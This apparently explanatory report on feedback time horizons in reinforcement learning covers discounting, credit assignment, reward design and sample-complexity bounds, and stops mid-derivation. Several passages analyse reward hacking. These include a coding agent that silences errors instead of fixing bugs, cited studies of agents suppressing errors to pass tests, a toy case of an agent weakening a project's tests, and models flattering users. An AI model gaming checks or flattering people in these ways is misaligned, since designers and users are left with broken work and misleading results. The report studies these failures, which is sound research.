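# Feedback time horizon: the tradeoff between easy learning and fidelity to what designers want

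## What a feedback horizon is and three ways to shorten it

Reinforcement learning trains a computer system, called an agent, by giving its actions numerical scores and adjusting its behaviour so that later scores are higher. Engineers train game-playing programs, robots and language models this way. An action can be scored immediately, as when a rater marks a chatbot's reply as soon as it appears, or only after its consequences are known. The feedback time horizon of a training set-up is how far ahead the scores, and the learning based on them, take consequences into account. A short horizon usually makes training faster and cheaper, but it can also produce an agent that gets high early scores and does badly on the results its designers cared about.

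In current writing about AI agents, "time horizon" often means a measure of capability, the length of the tasks, in human working time, that an agent completes at some fixed success rate, such as 50%. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) distinguishes that measure from a task's own horizon, the number of successive decisions the task requires. A feedback horizon differs from both. Two agents could learn the same fifty-step task with different feedback horizons, one from a score after every step and the other from a single score at the end.

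### Rewards, returns and credit

At each step, the agent observes the state of its environment and chooses an action. The rule it uses to choose is called its policy. In modern systems, the policy is usually a neural network that gives each possible action a probability. The environment, or a person or program acting as judge, supplies a reward, a single number. A run from start to finish is called an episode.

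Training aims to raise the return, the sum of the rewards that follow an action. Most methods count late rewards for less:

$$G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \gamma^2 R_{t+3} + \dots = \sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k R_{t+k+1}$$

Here R_{t+1} is the immediate reward for the action at step t, and γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1. Each additional step of delay multiplies a reward by γ. When γ = 0, only the immediate reward counts, and when γ = 1, delay doesn't reduce a reward's value.

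An agent that earned one point at every step forever would have a return of 1 + γ + γ² + …, which adds up to 1/(1−γ). This number is the effective horizon, roughly how many steps ahead still matter, which is 10 for γ = 0.9 and 100 for γ = 0.99. *Decision-Theoretic Planning* (2011) also interprets it as the average working life, in steps, of a robot that breaks down with probability 1−γ at every step. Maximising the robot's discounted reward is the same as maximising its total reward over that uncertain working life.

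Rewards beyond the effective horizon still count. For γ = 0.95, the horizon is 20 steps, but later rewards carry about 36 per cent of the total weight. *General Discounting versus Average Reward* instead uses the delay beyond which at most half the weight remains, which is about 14 steps for the same γ.

Two more quantities connect returns to learning. The value function V(s) is the return that a given policy earns on average from state s. The advantage of an action is how much better it is than the policy's average behaviour in the same state:

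$$A(s,a) = Q(s,a) - V(s)$$

where Q(s,a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s and following the policy afterwards. Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, explain why learning should run on this difference. A training update ought to make better-than-average actions more probable and worse-than-average ones less probable, and the sign of the advantage separates them.

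The algorithm has to estimate advantages from experience, and delayed feedback makes this harder. If one score arrives after fifty actions, the algorithm has to work out how much each action contributed to it. This is the problem of credit assignment. Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues (2023) trace it to a 1961 paper by Minsky in *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, and describe it as learning an action's influence on an outcome from a finite amount of experience. Some widely used methods barely address it. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a standard algorithm for training language models, runs the same task several times, compares each run's final reward with the group's average, and gives every action in a run the same advantage. Tan, Yang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* that a pointless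 detour in a successful run then gets as much credit as the decisive step.

### Patch or fix

Suppose a coding agent finds a bug. It can patch the symptom, for example by silencing the error message, and earn 1 point immediately. Or it can fix the cause, which earns nothing immediately but earns 3 points three steps later, when other work that depends on the code succeeds. The designers value every point equally, regardless of when the agent earns it.

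The patch has a return of 1, and the fix has a return of 3γ³. The patch therefore has the higher return when γ is below the cube root of one third, about 0.69.

| Discount factor γ | Effective horizon (steps) | Return of the patch | Return of the fix | Higher return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | patch |
| 0.5 | 2 | 1 | 0.375 | patch |
| 0.693 | 3.3 | 1 | 1.00 | tie |
| 0.9 | 10 | 1 | 2.19 | fix |
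| 0.99 | 100 | 1 | 2.91 | fix |

The advantages change sign at the same point. If an agent currently patches half the time and fixes half the time, its average return with γ = 1 is 2. The patch then has an advantage of −1 and the fix +1, so training moves the agent towards fixing. With γ = 0.5 the average return is 0.6875, which gives the patch an advantage of +0.3125 and the fix −0.3125, so training on the same rewards moves the agent towards patching.

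A longer horizon does not always bring the agent closer to what the designers want. *Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a fork in which the right-hand branch gives rewards of 0, then 50, then −50. The return of that branch is 50γ − 50γ², which is zero at γ = 0, peaks at 12.5 when γ = 0.5 and falls back to zero at γ = 1. The left branch is the better choice for very small and very large γ, and the right branch is better for values in between. If the designers count all three rewards equally, lengthening the horizon from one step (γ = 0) to two (γ = 0.5) makes the agent's choice worse, because the agent now gives the 50 half its full weight but the −50 only a quarter.

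Real coding agents produce patches much like the one in the example. *SWE-Milestone* (2026), which tests agents on continuing software development, describes an agent that deleted a function for checking whether code is inside a loop, then suppressed the corresponding error for a whole class of expressions. According to the paper, agents in such cases pass the tests by bluntly suppressing errors and leave damage that automated scoring misses.

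In *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?*, Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how much coding agents' earlier changes hurt their later work. They rebuilt 100 sequences of three maintenance tasks from 50 real Python projects and ran each later task twice with the same agent, once on top of the human developers' earlier changes and once on top of the agent's own. Agents solved 5.6 percentage points fewer tasks when they built on their own work, and the gap grew to 14.0 points when all earlier tests also had to pass. Most of the gap came from defects the agents had left in the code, since two-thirds of the codebases they inherited from themselves were failing earlier tests. The disadvantage disappeared when the inherited code passed those tests and the next task still needed doing.

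*Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?* (2026) found that success on later tasks dropped more often than not across four benchmarks and four models. It identifies subtle drift in the code's behaviour as the clearest sign of a problem in the code itself. Neither study varied how the agents learned, so neither can show that a short training horizon caused the bad patches. They show only that a score covering a single task leaves out problems that appear in the next one.

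### The standard, and what designers can shorten

The evaluation horizon is the span of time over which the designers care about results. In the example, it extends at least as far as the fix's 3 points. The designers judge the agent over this horizon, and their training choices don't change it. Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015) make this separation mathematically in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy* by using two discount factors. One is a fixed part of the problem definition, and the other is a setting of the planning algorithm that may be smaller.

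Designers can shorten the feedback itself in three ways.

**The optimisation horizon** is how long after an action a reward can arrive and still affect how training reinforces that action. Lowering γ shortens it, as in the table. Schulman and colleagues want to maximise the undiscounted total reward, but they deliberately lower γ to make their estimates less noisy. This biases the estimates, since it effectively drops effects that arrive much later than 1/(1−γ) steps. When γ = 0, training is myopic, and each action is reinforced only by its immediate score.

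**The judgement horizon** is how much of an action's consequences the judge has seen when scoring it. A reviewer who marks the agent's change as soon as it is finished has seen none. If that reviewer gives 1 point to the patch and 0 to the fix, and nobody revisits the marks, the agent learns to patch at every γ, because the 3 points never enter the data. A reviewer who foresees the fix's benefit can still award those 3 points early (foresight feedback). Alternatively, the judge can see real or simulated consequences before scoring (hindsight feedback), as *RLHS* (2025) does by showing raters simulated outcomes of a chatbot's advice.

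**Feedback spacing** is the number of actions or amount of time between one score and the next. *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Feedback* (Du, Winnicki and colleagues, 2025) models it by dividing an episode of H steps into m equal segments, with one score at the end of each. Setting m = H gives a score at every step, and m = 1 gives a single score for the whole episode. The objective is total reward over the episode for every m, but spacing can change how hard that objective is to learn. More segments help a great deal when each score is a thumbs up or down, but hardly at all when each score is the exact sum of the segment's rewards.

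In the patch-or-fix example, scoring every step gives rewards of 1, 0, 0, 0 for the patch and 0, 0, 0, 3 for the fix. Scoring once at the end gives totals of 1 and 3. With γ = 1, the two schemes rank the options identically. With a lower γ, which shortens the optimisation horizon, scoring every step can favour the patch because only the fix's reward is discounted. Scoring once at the end is then more faithful to what the designers want, because both rewards are multiplied by γ³ and the fix wins at any γ above 0.

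### How the three come apart

These settings need not move together, though people often speak of "short feedback" as if they did. A judge can watch a whole episode and only then score each step, which combines a long judgement horizon with close spacing. For example, after a successful run, Tan and colleagues put the final outcome into the language model's prompt and have the model recompute how probable each earlier action was, given that outcome. Actions that come out more probable than the run's average get extra credit.

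The reverse, a short judgement horizon with a long optimisation horizon, is also common. A judge scores each step immediately, but training adds up all the later scores to determine how strongly to reinforce an early action. An early action can then gain credit for raising a score given several steps later, even if the judge of that action saw no value in it. Knox and Stone, in *Learning Non-Myopically from Human-Generated Reward*, treat the two horizons as separate choices. A person supplies the rewards, and the learning algorithm may discount future reward heavily or give it real weight.

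*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) trains an agent with γ = 0, so the agent learns to maximise only the immediate reward for each action. An overseer sets that reward and includes an estimate of how useful the action will be later, which means the foresight comes from the overseer rather than the learning algorithm. A coding agent trained this way learns to fix the bug, as long as the overseer recognises that the fix is worth 3.

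### Reward hacking and the fidelity gap

Rewards are often flawed, unlike those discussed so far, and this makes reward hacking possible. Reward hacking means earning high reward through behaviour the designers did not want. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026) lists familiar forms in language models: padding answers because raters favour length, flattering the user, and exploiting flaws in how coding tasks are checked. Farquhar and colleagues distinguish single-action hacks from multi-step hacks, in which at least two steps are necessary and neither is enough alone. The optimisation horizon matters most for multi-step hacks, because an agent has to gain credit for the preparatory step before it can learn the rest.

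Formal definitions of reward hacking compare two reward functions, a proxy used in training and a true one that expresses what the designers want. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) says hacking occurs when optimising an imperfect proxy leads to poor performance on the true reward. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) counts performance as poor when the optimised policy scores lower on the true reward than a chosen base policy did. An agent that began by patching half the time and ended by always patching would meet this threshold, because its average true reward would have dropped from 2 points to 1.

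A training method can fall short without any hacking, however. The agent with γ = 0.5 has a perfectly accurate reward function and still patches. The fidelity gap covers both cases. It is the shortfall of a trained policy, measured over the evaluation horizon, against the best policy available:

$$\text{fidelity gap}(\pi) = J_{\text{eval}}(\pi_{\text{best}}) - J_{\text{eval}}(\pi)$$

where J_eval is the expected true return over the evaluation horizon. An agent that always patches has a gap of 3 − 1 = 2, and one that patches a tenth of the time has a gap of 0.2. Jiang and colleagues use nearly the same quantity under the name "planning loss", except that they take the largest shortfall over all starting states. Their version makes plain that a gap can have more than one source, because the policy they measure comes both from a shortened discount factor and from a model of the world estimated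 on limited data. A positive gap alone therefore does not convict the horizon.

Shortening a feedback horizon may simply speed learning, or it may also change what the agent learns or protect against a faulty reward. In the coding example, closer spacing with γ = 1 only speeds learning, while lowering γ past 0.69 changes the result. To see how a shorter horizon can protect, suppose the agent can also spend its first step weakening the project's tests, which earns nothing at once and 5 points three steps later, although the designers value the outcome at 0. With γ = 1 the agent tampers, and the fidelity gap is 3. Below a γ of about 0.58, tampering has a lower discounted value than the patch, so the agent patches and the gap falls to 2. No discount factor leads the agent to the fix, because tampering earns 5 points at the same step where the fix earns 3. The designers would have to change the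 score itself to get the fix.

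## Why earlier feedback makes learning easier

Suppose an agent that is still learning makes 50 yes-or-no choices in each episode by flipping a fair coin. At every step, one answer is right and earns a point. If a judge scores each choice immediately, the agent only has to try an answer once to know whether it is right. If the judge reports only the total, the right answer at step 7 still raises that total by 1, but the other 49 choices add noise with a standard deviation of 3.5. The agent can compare episodes in which it answered yes at step 7 with episodes in which it answered no, but it needs about 196 episodes to bring the standard error of that comparison down to half a point. For H choices, the number of episodes needed is 4(H−1), so 5 choices would need 16.

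Although the late score here is perfectly accurate, it is weak evidence about any one choice because it reflects all 50 at once.

### How noise grows with episode length

Language models rarely learn by comparing answers at one step at a time. Most training uses policy gradients, which adjust all the network's parameters together in a direction estimated from sampled runs. In the simplest version, called REINFORCE, one run of H actions gives the estimate

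$$\hat g = R\sum_{t=1}^{H} u_t, \qquad u_t = \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid \text{history})$$

where R is the run's total reward, θ stands for the parameters, and u_t is the change in parameters that would most quickly make action a_t more probable. A high R reinforces every action in the run, including the useless ones. Only averaging over many runs cancels the credit that useless actions pick up by luck.

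Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Optimal Token Baseline*, trace the noise to two sources. Each u_t averages zero over the policy's own random choices, so the sum behaves like a random walk, and its variance rises with the number of steps. A reward that arrives only at the end also multiplies every term, which spreads its randomness over the whole run. Under simplifying assumptions, *Agentic ESOpt* (2026) also derives roughly linear growth in this part of the variance. It notes that evolution strategies, unlike policy gradients, randomise the parameters instead of each action, so they don't add a noise term with every step. According to the paper, even evolution strategies can struggle on longer tasks, because the returns may become sparser and less useful for telling good runs from bad ones.

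If the coin-flipping agent has a separate logistic parameter for each choice, the true gradient for each parameter is 1/4. The single-episode estimate, computed after subtracting the average total from R, has a standard deviation of √(H−1)/4. That is twice the true gradient for 5 choices, 7 times for 50 and about 22 times for 500. If the agent instead uses each choice's own immediate score, minus its average, the estimate equals the true gradient in every episode.

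The number subtracted from the reward is called a baseline. Without it, the noise for 50 choices would be about 50 times the signal instead of 7 times. GRPO uses the group average as its baseline. *From Outcomes to Actions* (2026) finds that such approximations can work in single-turn tasks but become inaccurate in long interactions with tools. After thirty tool calls, two runs of the same task may be in situations so different that one average describes neither well. Rare actions can make this worse by producing disproportionately large gradients that amplify the error.

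In the experiments by Li and colleagues, models often learned well for hundreds of steps and then collapsed as the size of the gradient suddenly surged. Their remedy gives each token (a word or piece of a word) its own baseline, which gives more weight to runs that have accumulated more gradient up to that point. It doesn't change when the reward arrives. With this change, groups of 4 runs matched the performance of groups of 32, and token use fell by more than 65 per cent. Some of the trouble with late rewards therefore comes from how the algorithm processes them, and better processing can provide part of the benefit of earlier feedback.

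### The reward horizon

Laud and DeJong (2003), in *The Influence of Reward on the Speed of Reinforcement Learning*, tried to pin down how long an agent must wait for informative feedback. They call this the reward horizon. A task has a reward horizon of H if it meets two conditions:

1. Take any state that the best policy visits and cut the task off H actions later. Solving this shorter problem gives the best first action for the full task, within a given chance of failure.
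2. In every such shorter problem, the best policy stands out clearly enough from its competitors. The spread of their returns, relative to the difference between their averages, stays below a fixed limit.

The second condition excludes tasks where the answer is available within H steps but is so noisy that finding it would take unreasonably many trials.

In the patch-or-fix example, without discounting, the reward horizon is 4 because the fix earns its 3 points only with the fourth action. Over any shorter span, the patch earns 1 point and the fix earns 0. A reviewer who awarded the 3 points immediately would cut the reward horizon to 1. The reward horizon depends on the task and its rewards, whereas the optimisation horizon is a setting of the training method. A short optimisation horizon is harmless if the reward horizon is even shorter.

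The cost of a long reward horizon comes from the number of alternatives the agent has to compare. If |A| actions are available and each can lead to at most k different next states, Laud and DeJong put the maximum number of candidate policies at

$$k^{H-1}|A|^{H}$$

The first state offers |A| choices, and each later step multiplies the number of policies by k|A|. With 4 actions and k = 2, there are 4 policies for H = 1, 16,384 for H = 5 and about 537 million for H = 10. The formula gives too low a count for many random environments, because a complete policy must include an action for every possible outcome. With two actions, two outcomes per action and H = 3, the formula gives 32 policies, but there are 128.

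The HORIZON_LEARN algorithm solves the task state by state. When the agent reaches a state it hasn't solved, it samples every candidate policy for the next H steps equally often, finds the one with the best average return and fixes that policy's first action for that state. Fixing early actions makes later states on the good path easier to reach, so the agent solves those next. The algorithm stops when enough episodes in a row pass only through solved states.

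The number of episodes needed grows exponentially with H, and slightly faster than linearly with the size of the "critical region", the states that a near-optimal policy is likely to visit. The bound doesn't depend on the total number of states, so a task with an enormous number of states can take few episodes to learn if good behaviour stays within a small region and its rewards are prompt.

Laud and DeJong also tested ordinary Q-learning, an algorithm that estimates the value of each action in each state, on a simulated two-legged walker that took about 30 actions per episode. They added a reward that had worked well in their earlier research and varied how often the walker received that reward's average.

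| Extra reward arrives | Episodes until the walker averaged 11 metres |
|---|---|
| after every action | 1,400 |
| after every 5 actions | 2,700 |
| after every 15 actions | 4,500 |
| never | 7,000 |

Making the extra reward fifteen times rarer roughly tripled the learning time, a real slowdown but far from exponential growth. The exponential bound describes an algorithm that tests every policy separately, and Q-learning avoids much of that work by building each estimate on the estimates for later states. The last row reflects more than delay, because an agent that never gets the extra reward also loses the designers' knowledge of good walking.

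### Designing rewards that need less lookahead

If the reward horizon depends on the rewards, designers can try to choose rewards that shorten it without changing which behaviour is best. In *Designing Rewards for Fast Learning*, Sowerby, Zhou and Littman (2022) measure how much lookahead a reward function requires by its "subjective discount", the smallest discount factor for which the target policy is optimal at that value and at every value from there up to the task's own discount factor. In the patch-or-fix example, the subjective discount is about 0.69 when fixing is the target.

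They first tested whether the subjective discount predicts learning speed. They generated about 10 million random reward functions for a small grid with a goal and a lava square, and about 5,000 of them made the target policy optimal. All of these would eventually teach the same behaviour, but Q-learning reached it at very different speeds. Rewards with a low subjective discount were reliably among the faster ones.

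They then used linear programming to find rewards directly, choosing values between −1 and 1 that maximise the "action gap", the margin by which the target action beats the next best. The margin had to hold both at the task's own discount factor and at a lower one, so that an agent with less lookahead would make the same choices. On the grid, the resulting rewards produced 88,364 correct actions in 100,000 steps, against 83,666 for the original rewards. Learning was fastest when the lower discount factor was set to an intermediate value rather than as low as possible.

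A further test shows that frequent rewards can slow learning. On a chain of 60 states with the goal at the far end, an agent that received the same small bonus at every third state learned more slowly than one with no subgoal bonuses. The constant bonuses had a subjective discount of about 0.95, the task's own discount factor, so they did not reduce the lookahead required. Bonuses that rose towards the goal lowered the subjective discount to 0.82, and the agent learned much faster. Rewarding every state could lower it to 0.21, but another equally dense reward function, with an action gap near zero, performed much worse.

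The linear program needs the target policy as an input to compute the rewards. It shows what makes a reward easy to learn from, but it can't help designers who don't yet know what good behaviour looks like in each state.

### When a longer task needs hardly any more episodes

Length is not always the obstacle. In 2018 Jiang and Agarwal conjectured that the number of episodes an agent needs must grow at least polynomially with their length, even after rescaling the total reward to lie between 0 and 1. Wang, Du and colleagues (2020), in *Is Long Horizon Reinforcement Learning More Difficult Than Short Horizon Reinforcement Learning?*, proved them wrong. For a task with |S| states and |A| actions, their algorithm finds a policy within ε of the best after a number of episodes that grows, apart from smaller logarithmic factors, no faster than

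$$\frac{|S|^5\,|A|^4\,(\log H)^3}{\varepsilon^3}$$

Lengthening episodes from 10 steps to 1,000 multiplies this expression by 27. Under the same assumptions, a bound that scales with H², as several earlier ones did, would grow by a factor of 10,000.

The algorithm needs fewer episodes because it reuses experience. It records the outcome each time the agent takes an action in a state. To evaluate a new policy, it combines these recorded outcomes in sequence to form a synthetic episode, and it returns to the real environment only when the records would be too likely to run out. A long episode in a small world passes through the same states repeatedly, so it supplies many outcomes to reuse.

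This depends on having few states and on each action having the same chances of each outcome whenever the agent takes it. The coin-flipping task fits badly because the right answer can differ at every step, which means the step number has to be part of the state. A task with 50 choices then needs at least 50 states, so the bound depends on length again through |S|⁵. A language agent's state includes everything it has read and written so far and almost never repeats.

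The bound is also far from practical. For 10 states, 4 actions and ε = 0.1, the expression without its logarithms is about 26 billion episodes. The older H² bound, |S||A|H²/ε², is lower than that until episodes reach roughly 2,500 steps. Later papers in this line of work include Zhang, Ji and Du's *Is Reinforcement Learning More Difficult Than Bandits?* and *Settling the Horizon-Dependence of Sample Complexity in Reinforcement Learning* (2021). But any result that counts episodes leaves out the extra steps needed to run longer ones.

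### When one score at the end is enough

An agent can receive a reward for each step, called process supervision, or only a total for the whole episode, called outcome supervision. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (Jia, Rakhlin and Xie, 2025) shows that outcome supervision is not fundamentally harder to learn from in a standard setting where the agent learns from a fixed set of recorded episodes.

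Their method uses regression to recover the missing step rewards, looking for a reward function whose values, summed over each episode, come as close as possible to the recorded totals. For example, in the coin-flipping task, the total is a starting constant plus 50 unknown contributions, so 51 suitably varied episodes can provide enough equations to solve for all of them. Comparing yes with no separately at each step discards most of that information.

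For any policy π, the recovered rewards misjudge its expected return by at most about

$$H^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{C\,\log(|\mathcal R|/\delta)}{n}}$$

Here n is the number of recorded episodes, |ℛ| is the number of candidate reward functions (the true one must be among them), and δ is the allowed probability of failure. C measures coverage. It is the largest ratio, over all state-action pairs, of the probability that π reaches the pair to the probability that the data-collecting policy reaches it.

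A cruder analysis would compare the probabilities of whole episodes, but that ratio can be exponentially larger. If the data come from coin flips and π always answers correctly, π is twice as likely as the data to take the right action at each step, so C = 2. But π is 2⁵⁰ times as likely to produce a perfect 50-step episode. The smaller ratio is enough because episodes with many different beginnings and endings pass through the same state. If the recovered rewards were too high before that state and too low after it, the errors might cancel in one episode, but they would show up in other combinations of beginnings and endings.

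Jia and colleagues conclude that any advantage of process supervision in practice probably reflects weak algorithms. The collapsing training runs described earlier and the large saving from a better baseline both fit that view. GRPO, for example, has no mechanism for recovering step rewards.

For language models, though, the theorem is less reassuring than it seems. If each token is an action and the state is all the text so far, texts that begin differently can never reach the same state. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that C then essentially becomes the ratio for whole episodes. The formal equivalence still holds, because the same coverage problem weakens the standard guarantees for process supervision. But both guarantees may then require impossible amounts of data, and they no longer show which method will do better. The factor H³ᐟ² also matters, because it means that doubling the length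 of the task can require eight times as many episodes for the same accuracy.

The equivalence can fail when the agent has to collect its own data. In *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025) find that, in environments with good coverage, learning from outcome scores takes only about H times as many episodes as learning from per-step rewards. But they also construct two-step tasks where an agent that sees each step's reward needs on the order of d²/ε² episodes, where d is the number of parameters describing the reward, while one that sees only the total needs a number exponential in d. Since a delay of one step is enough to cause this gap, the difficulty comes from the shape of the reward function rather than the length of the task. They also show that the natural extension of the regression method, which learns a reward model first and then explores with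 it, can leave the agent stuck in regions where it never gathers the data it needs.

### What one score costs a language-model agent

Late feedback now hinders learning most in language-model agents. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey, puts a typical reasoning run, such as the solution to a maths problem, at between 500 and more than 30,000 tokens. Agents that use tools take 10 to over 100 turns and often go through 100,000 to 500,000 tokens or more before they receive a single score. Runs in one software-engineering set-up averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens.

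Toby Ord's analysis for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), measures in bits how much information a model can learn from feedback. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. A language model first learns by predicting the next token in existing text, and Ord estimates that each token offers it about 3 bits for most of that training. A pass-or-fail score offers at most 1 bit per run. That is at most 0.0001 bits per token for reasoning runs of 10,000 tokens, and at most 0.000001 for agent tasks that need a million tokens, roughly three million times less than next-token prediction offers.

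A pass-or-fail score carries at most 1 bit of information, which it reaches when the agent succeeds half the time. At a success rate of 90 per cent it carries about 0.47 bits, and at 99 per cent about 0.08. Training an agent to be highly reliable therefore takes an especially large number of scored attempts.

These figures are upper limits on what a model could learn. Ord notes that a model may not absorb everything in its training text, much of which is trivial, while success or failure at a task is nearly always worth knowing. Scoring partial success can also provide more than 1 bit. Reinforcement learning has clearly worked, and Ord guesses that it teaches narrow skills in depth and that the shortage of information leads to a lack of breadth.

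The tasks have since grown much longer. The usual figures for task length come from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, and measure the length of tasks that models complete with a 50 per cent success rate. METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), was published in November 2026. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the best models can now complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length is doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

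Those are hours of human work, and an agent may finish much sooner. For training, the relevant measure is how many tokens the agent uses per score. Ord guessed about a million output tokens for tasks that take a person an hour and a half. If token use rose in proportion to human working time, a 40-hour task would take about 27 million tokens, and a pass-or-fail score would still provide at most 1 bit of information.

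The headline time horizon also needs careful interpretation. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and found that tasks that take humans 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than those that take 2 minutes. Moving from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks is therefore much easier than moving from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares benchmark-based estimates with data on real work inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80 per cent success rate, the benchmark-based estimates are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's.

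Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning has driven gains in coding and mathematics, where a program can check the answer, but is harder to apply where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff judged none of the results useful. Slow feedback could explain this uneven progress, but so could unclear standards of success, and METR's tests do not separate the two.

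## How much a shorter horizon can cost

Designers who cannot get feedback sooner can lower the discount factor, so that training mostly ignores feedback that arrives late. In the patch-or-fix example, this lost 2 points. Jiang and colleagues worked out how much an agent can lose in general when it plans with a discount factor γ and its designers judge it with a larger one, γ_eval. They also showed that the shorter horizon can give better results, even by the designers' long-run standard, if the agent has little data about its environment.

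### A bound with two terms

The agent in their analysis has tried every action in every state n times and recorded which state came next. It treats the recorded frequencies as the true probabilities and computes the best policy for discount factor γ. It knows the rewards exactly, and they all lie between 0 and R_max. With probability at least 1−δ, its loss against the best policy, measured with γ_eval from the worst starting state, is at most

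$$\frac{\gamma_{\text{eval}}-\gamma}{(1-\gamma_{\text{eval}})(1-\gamma)}R_{\max}+\frac{2R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt{\frac{1}{2n}\log\frac{2|S||A||\Pi_\gamma|}{\delta}}$$

Here |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions, and |Π_γ| is the number of policies that could be optimal at γ in some environment with the same states, actions and rewards. The formula is easier to read with effective horizons, H = 1/(1−γ) and H_eval = 1/(1−γ_eval):

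$$R_{\max}(H_{\text{eval}}-H)\;+\;2R_{\max}H^2\sqrt{\frac{\log(2|S||A||\Pi_\gamma|/\delta)}{2n}}$$

The truncation term, the part before the plus sign, limits how much value is lost by ignoring late rewards. Moving from γ to γ_eval raises the weight of a reward t steps ahead from γᵗ to γ_evalᵗ, and these increases add up to H_eval − H. Any policy's value therefore rises by between 0 and R_max(H_eval − H). With an accurate model, the agent's policy is at least as good at γ as the policy the designers would prefer, so at γ_eval it can be worse by at most R_max(H_eval − H). The truncation term falls as H grows and is zero when H = H_eval.

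The other part, the overfitting term, is the error from planning with an inaccurate model. It contains two factors of H because an agent that misjudges where an action leads also misjudges up to R_max H of future reward, and it can repeat the mistake at each of the roughly H steps that matter. The term shrinks only with the square root of the number of samples, so halving it takes four times as many.

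It also grows slightly faster than H², because |Π_γ| rises with γ. At γ = 0, barring ties, only the policy that always takes the action with the highest immediate reward can be optimal, whatever the environment is like. As γ approaches 1, the number of policies that can be optimal reaches at least |A| to the power |S|−2, which for ten states and two actions is 256 of the 1,024 possible policies. The number never falls as γ rises. For example, if a policy is optimal at γ = 0.5 in some environment, it is also optimal at γ = 0.9 in a slower version of that environment, where every action leaves the agent where it is with probability 8/9. This is because an agent with γ = 0.9 ranks policies in the slower environment in the same order as an agent with γ = 0.5 ranks them in the original. Every policy that can be optimal at 0.5 can therefore be optimal at 0.9 too. Jiang and colleagues compare this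 to fitting a curve through a few data points, where a more flexible family of curves is more likely to fit the noise.

With γ_eval = 0.99 and γ = 0.9, the truncation term is 90 R_max. The highest possible return is 100 R_max, so the guarantee rules out almost nothing, but losses of nearly 90 R_max can occur. For example, an agent might have to choose between getting R_max on each of the next 7 steps and nothing afterwards, or nothing for 7 steps and R_max on every step after that. At γ = 0.9, the early rewards are worth 5.2 R_max and the late ones 4.8 R_max, so the agent takes the early ones. At γ = 0.99, they are worth 6.8 R_max and 93.2 R_max, so this choice loses 86 R_max. The bound is therefore nearly tight for the worst environment, though it is very loose for ordinary ones.

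The overfitting term is just as conservative. For ten states and two actions, with δ = 0.05 and all 1,024 policies counted, the horizon that minimizes the bound doesn't reach 10 steps until the agent has about 10,900 samples of every action in every state. Even then, the bound only guarantees a loss below 95 R_max. It shows whether each quantity lengthens or shortens the best horizon, but it is too loose to use for picking γ.

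### How short the best horizon was in practice

To test ordinary cases, Jiang and colleagues generated 1,000 random decision problems with ten states and two actions. Each action led to one of five possible next states, average rewards lay between 0 and 1, and γ_eval was 0.99. The agent saw between 5 and 50 ten-step runs of random behaviour, or about 2.5 to 25 samples per state-action pair. It estimated the transitions and rewards from those runs, planned with values of γ from 0 to 0.99, and then acted in the real environment.

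The agent did better in its own estimated model as γ rose, but its loss in the real environment was U-shaped, with the lowest point well below γ = 0.99. The best γ rose with the amount of data in almost all of the 1,000 problems, but its average stayed between 0.4 and 0.65. These values give an effective horizon of less than three steps, while the designers judge performance over about 100 steps.

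In random problems, though, a poor choice of γ does little harm. In the example that Jiang and colleagues plot, the loss averaged over starting states stays below 5 out of a possible 100 even for poor choices. Each action scatters the agent over half of the states, so an early choice soon has little effect on where the agent is. We can therefore infer little from such problems about software projects, where the effects of a bad early choice can last for months. *Discount Factor as a Regularizer in Reinforcement Learning* (2020) finds that the benefit of a low discount factor depends on how evenly the data cover the task and on how quickly the task mixes, meaning how soon the starting state stops affecting later states. It also notes settings in which a low discount factor does harm.

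The best γ depends on how accurate the model is, and more data is only one way to improve accuracy. *POMRL* (2022) gave agents some correct prior knowledge of the transitions and found that the best γ rose as the agents gave that knowledge more weight, even when the number of samples stayed the same. Jiang and colleagues found a similar pattern in a planner that had a perfect simulator but could run only a limited number of simulations before each move. They tested depths of up to 20 steps on RockSample, a problem whose episodes usually last hundreds of steps, and the planner always did best at an intermediate depth. The best depth increased as the number of simulations rose from 5,000 to 20,000 and then 100,000.

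A designer can look for the best γ by cross-validation. For each candidate γ, the designer plans on part of the data and evaluates the resulting policy with γ_eval in a model built from the rest. In the random problems, this came close to the best fixed γ at every data size, whereas 0.3, 0.6 and 0.99 each did badly at some size. Cross-validation detects overfitting because the held-out data have different noise, but it cannot detect consistently wrong rewards because the held-out data contain them too.

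### When the rewards are wrong

Jiang and colleagues also prove a version of the bound for rewards estimated from samples, but those estimates become accurate with enough data. More data would not correct a judge who consistently overrates flattering answers. How would that bias affect the best horizon?

The following derivation is this report's own. Suppose the agent trains on a reward that differs from the true one by at most ε in every state and for every action. Over a whole run, discounted at γ, the errors can change a policy's value by at most

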